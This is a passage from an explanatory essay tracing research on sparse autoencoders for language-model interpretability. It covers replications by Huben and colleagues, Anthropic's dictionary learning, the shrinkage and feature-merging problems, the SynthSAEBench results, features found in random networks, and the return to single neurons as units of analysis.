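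Even the good scores were modest. The group listed the first five features in one early layer without selecting them, and these scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The scores also couldn't be used to choose a dictionary size, because features from dictionaries with fewer entries than the residual stream has dimensions were about as interpretable as those from larger ones.

This time the default basis was no more interpretable than random directions, though it had done much better in July. The group had set negative activations to zero for both baselines, which may explain the change.

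They also tested whether the features had a causal role in the model. In the indirect-object task, a model reads that Alice and Bob went to a store and that Alice gave a snack to someone, and it should predict "Bob". The group ran the model on a second version with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob" and saved the feature activations. They then ran it on the original sentence and changed selected features to their values from the second run:

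x′ = x + Σⱼ (c̄ⱼ − cⱼ)fⱼ

Here fⱼ is the direction of feature j, cⱼ is its activation on the original sentence and c̄ⱼ is its activation on the altered one. If the selected features carry the relevant information, the model's predictions should move towards those for "Vanessa". The group measured the remaining gap with KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

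In layer 11 of Pythia-410M, Cunningham and Riggs could narrow the gap between the model's output and the target output to a given size with fewer and smaller changes when they used sparse-coding features instead of principal components. A dictionary trained without the L1 penalty had no such advantage, so the advantage seems to have come from sparsity. Changing enough principal components closed the gap completely, but the sparser dictionaries could not do this because they didn't capture all the information in the residual stream.

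The model predicted text less well without the missing information. When the group replaced the residual stream at layer 2 of Pythia-70M with the autoencoder's reconstruction, perplexity rose from 25 to 40. The model became as uncertain as if it were choosing among 40 equally likely tokens instead of 25.

### What replaced the true features

On toy data, the researchers could check whether the autoencoder had found the right directions. For language models, Huben and colleagues instead tested whether people or language models could explain the directions, and whether changing them had sensible effects. A dictionary could pass both tests even if it were not the correct one, or if no correct one existed. Interpretability alone is particularly uncertain evidence of correctness, since *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) later reported broadly similar quality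 measures for random and trained networks.

Huben and colleagues looked for a "knee" in language-model activations, a point past which making the features sparser sharply increases reconstruction error, like the jump seen on toy data. They found only a smooth trade-off between sparsity and accuracy. They took this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to decompose the activations, but said that confirming it would require many more experiments. Nine months earlier, in a comment on Conjecture's report, an Anthropic researcher had reported clear knees on synthetic data but none yet on real data.

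Dead features were also no longer a reliable guide to dictionary size. In the residual stream, the group could train dictionaries with at least four times as many entries as dimensions before features began to die. In most MLP layers, a dictionary with twice as many entries as neurons might have less than half of them active enough to score, leaving fewer usable features than neurons. Many features died even without an L1 penalty. The group thought MLP features easily get stuck because the neurons' non-linearity leaves much of the activation space empty.

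Conjecture had seen no dead features in a similar kind of layer and had inferred that it contained a very large number of true features. Huben and colleagues saw many dead features in much smaller dictionaries. This suggests that in language models the number of dead features depends heavily on how the autoencoder is built and trained. More features stayed alive when the autoencoder used separate matrices for detection and reconstruction, as Conjecture's had.

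### Anthropic's parallel work

On 4 October 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*, which applied almost the same method to the MLP layer of a one-layer transformer. The layer had 512 neurons, and they trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors.

Huben compared the two projects in *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours*. Huben's group used about 10 million tokens, roughly 1/800 as many as Anthropic, but their language models were much larger. Not counting the parameters that convert tokens to vectors and back, Anthropic's model had about 200,000 parameters by Huben's estimate, compared with 19 million and 300 million in the two Pythia models. Anthropic also used separate matrices for detection and reconstruction, and periodically reset dead units so that they could learn something new. The resets addressed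 the problem that had limited Huben's group on MLP layers.

The extra data and the simple model let Bricken and colleagues test individual features more strictly. Text in Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which one feature was active. When they trained a second transformer from a different random seed, its dictionary contained a feature whose activations had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the first feature. They had no satisfactory single measure of success, so they relied on inspection, reconstruction error and how often features were active. They said that toy models with known features had been crucial to their early progress.

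Huben called the two projects "a form of replication". The projects support each other because the teams worked separately and found interpretable features in different models and different types of layer. But the teams used similar methods to judge interpretability, so a flaw in their standard could have misled both.

Huben and colleagues published their paper at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2024. Sharkey considered both papers to be uses of the method in Conjecture's report, and thought their complementary results partly supported publishing early. Sharkey estimated that the report saved the field up to four months. If so, Huben's group probably gained the most, because it built directly on the report.

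## When sparse autoencoders miss the true features

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) reproduced the toy result in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, a later version of the paper on random networks mentioned above. They generated data by Conjecture's procedure, trained autoencoders with an L1 penalty, and again found a range of penalties that gave near-perfect recovery, as long as the dictionary had enough units. Autoencoders begin to miss features when the data become more like language. They also make one error that Conjecture's scoring could not have detected.

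### Shrinkage

The undetected error is shrinkage: an L1 penalty makes the autoencoder underestimate how strongly a feature is active. Suppose that a single feature is active with strength 2, and that the autoencoder already has the right direction for it. If its hidden unit has activation x and the penalty coefficient is 1, the loss is

(2 − x)² + |x|

For positive x, the slope is −2(2 − x) + 1, which is zero at x = 1.5. The correct answer, x = 2, gives a perfect reconstruction but a loss of 2, while x = 1.5 gives a loss of 1.75. Training therefore settles on a strength that is a quarter too low. The reduction is always half the penalty coefficient, so weak features lose proportionally more. In this example, a feature with a strength of 0.5 or less would be set to zero.

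MMCS compares only directions, so a dictionary can score 1 even if every strength is wrong. Conjecture's heat maps are evidence that autoencoders recover feature directions, but they are not evidence that autoencoders recover feature strengths. Shrinkage is a known problem with L1 penalties, and the software for *SynthSAEBench* measures it by comparing output length with input length. Some later autoencoders avoid it by directly limiting the number of active units. For instance, a TopK autoencoder keeps the k largest activations without penalizing their size and sets the rest to zero.

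### Merged features

The L1 penalty can also distort the directions. In early 2024 Demian Till argued that an autoencoder might merge features that often occur together. If two features are at right angles and both active with strength 1, two separate units need a total activation of 2, while a single unit pointing halfway between them needs only √2 (about 1.41) for the same reconstruction.

Researchers soon tested this on a network that squeezed four features, which can be thought of as two shapes and two colours, into two dimensions. Each data vector contained one shape and one colour. The network stored the shapes at opposite ends of one axis and the colours at opposite ends of the other. Instead of the four features, the autoencoders mostly learned the diagonals, which stand for combinations such as "green circle".

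Commenters replied that shapes and colours were not the natural way to describe these data. In one dataset, the shape and the colour always had equal strength, so every point lay on a diagonal. The lead author conceded that this dataset's true features weren't the ones the study had claimed.

The other dataset is harder to dismiss, because the two strengths varied independently and the points filled a square. A commenter argued that the diagonals were still the natural directions, and the author accepted this too. The penalty slightly favours the diagonals. With strengths drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1, the average total activation is 1 when points are described by shape and colour, and about 0.94 when they are described by the diagonals. So an autoencoder can do well on its training objective and still miss the quantities that the experimenters varied.

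But these data were hardly sparse, since every feature was active half the time. A vector with only a shape or only a colour needs one unit on the original axes and two on the diagonals. By the same arithmetic, the original axes have the lower penalty when more than about 22% of vectors contain only one feature.

Riggs pointed the author to Conjecture's larger toy experiment, in which some settings had given essentially perfect recovery. The author asked whether recovery would be as good for a few features that almost always occur together, since most of the scores were averages over all features. Riggs agreed that someone would have to build such pairs into the data and check them individually.

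Mean max cosine similarity (MMCS) would conceal merged features because it averages over all features. If two of the 512 features merged into one direction halfway between them, each would have a cosine of 0.71 with it, but MMCS would still be 0.999 if every other feature were recovered exactly. With ten merged pairs it would be 0.989, a difference too small to notice on a heat map. Conjecture's features were also almost independent, so the experiment barely tested for merging.

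### SynthSAEBench

In February 2026 David Chanin and Adrià Garriga-Alonso released *SynthSAEBench*, a much harder test with 16,384 true features in 768 dimensions. That is about 21 features per dimension, compared with two in Conjecture's toy model. On average 34 features are active at a time. Feature frequencies follow a power law, and some features are correlated.

Most of the features also belong to a hierarchy of 128 trees. A feature can be active only when its parent is, just as "golden retriever" implies "dog". No two children of the same parent can be active together. With this structure, training strongly favors merging features. If the "golden retriever" unit's direction also includes "dog", the separate "dog" unit can stay inactive on golden retrievers, so fewer units are active. The "dog" unit then detects all dogs except golden retrievers. Researchers call this feature absorption.

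Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend autoencoders with only 4,096 units, a quarter of the number of features, because they expect dictionaries for language models to be too small as well. They score the learned directions with MCC, a stricter version of MMCS that pairs each direction with a different true feature and averages the cosines of the pairs, so duplicates no longer score well. They also use the F1 score to measure how well each unit detects its closest feature. It combines the share of the unit's activations that are correct with the share of the feature's occurrences that the unit detects.

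The results for autoencoders with about 25 active units per vector were:

| Autoencoder | MCC | F1 | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with L1 penalty | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| BatchTopK | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| JumpReLU | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Matryoshka | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.84 |

The standard autoencoder, the type Cunningham and Riggs replicated, had the worst MCC. BatchTopK limits the average number of active units, and JumpReLU sets any activation below a learned threshold to zero. The Matryoshka design also requires the first 128, 512 and 2,048 units to reconstruct the data on their own, which encourages the early units to learn common, general features.

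Matching pursuit picks its units one at a time, subtracting each one's contribution before choosing the next. It reconstructed the data best but had the lowest F1. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, its reconstructions improved but it recovered the features less well, apparently because it used accidental overlaps between features to fit the data. Conjecture's team had originally feared this failure, a dictionary that reconstructs the data well without recovering the true features. The simpler encoders seem less prone to it.

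An MCC of 1 is probably out of reach with so few units, so 0.60 is a little better than it looks. When an autoencoder has fewer units than there are features, tilting a unit's direction away from the true feature can reduce the error. For example, say features A and B are at right angles and both have strength 1, with A always active and B active half the time. If the autoencoder's only unit points along A, the squared error is 0 when B is absent and 1 when it is present, an average of 0.5. If the unit represents A plus half of B, the error is always 0.25. Training favours the second solution, although its cosine with A is only 0.89. Chanin and colleagues had described this in 2025 as feature hedging. When Chanin later gave a decoder with 4,096 units the true activations and trained only its directions, MCC still reached only about 0.87.

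Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also reported in 2025 that autoencoders learn the wrong features if researchers set the wrong level of sparsity. An autoencoder with too few active units has to cover several features with one unit, so it mixes features that tend to occur together. On *SynthSAEBench*, allowing more active units helped the autoencoders catch more occurrences of each feature but also produced more false alarms. Nobody knows the right number of active units for a language model. The features in Conjecture's data had very little correlation for an autoencoder to exploit, so the wide range of sparsity penalties that worked there is less reassuring than it seemed.

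Surprisingly, the standard autoencoder had the best MCC of all the designs when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the strength of each feature vary widely. Feature strengths in Conjecture's data also varied a lot relative to their average, which may be one reason such a simple method did so well there.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso concluded that the bottleneck is the autoencoders and their training, not the assumption that features are directions. That is true of their own data, which they built to satisfy the assumption, but it doesn't show that the assumption holds in language models. They also acknowledge that they don't know how many features or how much correlation a realistic benchmark should have.

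Some of the failures look fixable. In *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, Chanin describes leaving Claude Opus 4.6 to run experiments on the benchmark, with occasional suggestions. Within about two days, F1 rose from 0.88 to 0.97 and MCC from 0.78 to 0.84, close to the apparent ceiling. One of Claude's ideas, taken from a 2010 paper on sparse coding, was to have the encoder make an initial estimate and then correct it once using the reconstruction error. With more than three corrections, the autoencoder began to overfit.

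Chanin has not shown that these improvements carry over to language models. On those models, the correction step seemed to break at the strength that had worked best on the benchmark, and Chanin suspects that Claude had partly tuned the method to one synthetic dataset. Progress on language models is also hard to measure. Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) audited the standard set of tests for sparse autoencoders and concluded that researchers should stop using two of its measures.

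### Features in random networks

In 2023, Huben and colleagues compared autointerpretation scores for different methods on the same trained network. They could show that sparse coding found more explainable directions than the other methods, but they could not show that the network had learned those directions.

Heap and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They did the same for randomized copies of the models, in which they had replaced the weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. For each of 100 features per autoencoder, a language model wrote an explanation, then used it to judge whether highlighted tokens activated the feature. At the largest model size, the scores for the trained and randomized networks overlapped. Scores were near chance in a control that gave every token a new random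 vector each time it appeared.

A random network can have explainable features because its input already does. Suppose the input is x = Df, where the columns of D are feature directions and f is a list of mostly zero strengths. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)f. This changes the directions but not the sparse strengths, so an autoencoder can still find them. Heap and colleagues also passed Gaussian noise through a small random network and found that the output was sparser than the input, so random networks may also create some of the apparent structure.

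However, the features were not equally interesting, and the scores did not reflect the difference. Features from random networks tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens, which makes them easy to explain. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features.

This result weakens the 2023 evidence, but less than the paper's title suggests. Small random networks scored relatively badly, and Huben and colleagues computed their scores on the smallest model, Pythia-70M. Bricken and colleagues ran a similar control on their one-layer transformer, and the scores of the trained and random networks clearly differed. The control also doesn't affect the "Alice and Bob" experiment, which measured how features affected a trained model's predictions. But a high score on a large model is poor evidence of learned features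 unless someone has also scored a random version of that model.

### Usefulness

Even an imperfect dictionary could be useful, and several groups tested this in 2025. The usual comparison is with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's activations with labelled examples. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in March 2025 that probes detected harmful intent in prompts better than autoencoder features did, and it gave autoencoders a lower priority. Kantamneni and colleagues also found that year that autoencoders did worse than probes.

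*SynthSAEBench* reproduces this gap on data with known features. Probes averaged an F1 of 0.97, compared with 0.88 for the best autoencoder in the original tests. The information was therefore present and easy to read, but the autoencoders hadn't isolated it.

The comparison with probes is somewhat unfair to autoencoders, because a probe needs labelled examples of a concept someone has already thought of. Defenders of autoencoders argue that their real use is to discover concepts nobody knew to look for. I think they're probably right that probes can't do this, but relying on autoencoders for discovery makes missing and merged features a more serious problem, since a researcher looking for unknown concepts can't tell what the dictionary has left out.

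In January 2025, Sharkey and many co-authors listed problems with sparse dictionary learning that were still open, including large reconstruction errors, the assumption that features are linear, and the unexplained geometric relationships between features.

### The return to neurons

In June 2023, Cunningham and Riggs found that the features in a small transformer's MLP layer were spread over its neurons about as widely as random directions, which made single neurons look like the wrong units to study. Late-2026 work by Cammarata at Goodfire and by Shone and Dunlap at Anthropic suggests that single neurons may be good units after all.

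Cammarata retrained Inception v1, the image model with the cat-and-car neuron, using later architectural improvements but the same model size and training data. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%. When Cammarata made the network smaller, its neurons covered broader concepts, such as cars in general instead of particular types of car, but did not combine unrelated ones. Cammarata thinks that many neurons that look polysemantic started with one feature and came to detect others associated with it. One neuron began by detecting "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

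This conflicts more with the usual explanation of the 2023 finding than with the finding itself. Cunningham and Riggs measured how many neurons contribute to one learned feature, whereas Cammarata asked how many functions one neuron has. A feature for the Eiffel Tower could be spread over neurons for Paris, towers and tourism, each with its own clear meaning. Shone and Dunlap found something like this for facts. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented related concepts.

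The two findings also concern different parts of the network. Most of the 2023 paper was about the residual stream, which has no neurons. As Shone and Dunlap explain, each MLP neuron adds a fixed direction to that stream, scaled by its activation. Cunningham and Riggs's small transformer had four times as many neurons in each MLP layer as residual dimensions, so these directions could not all be at right angles. The residual stream can therefore be in superposition even if every neuron is monosemantic. In that case the neurons would already provide something like the dictionary an autoencoder tries to learn.

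Researchers still disagree about how few neurons a model needs at once. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, describes neurons as sparse and predictable. In one model, keeping the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons raised the prediction loss by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a little-known forum post, applied the same limit to 23 models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, but the largest Gemma 3 model still needed about 20 times as many per token as the smallest. Explaining one prediction could therefore involve many neurons, even if each is easy to understand.

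Neurons have the practical advantage of not requiring a trained dictionary. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that selected neurons could steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods. These neurons also generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.
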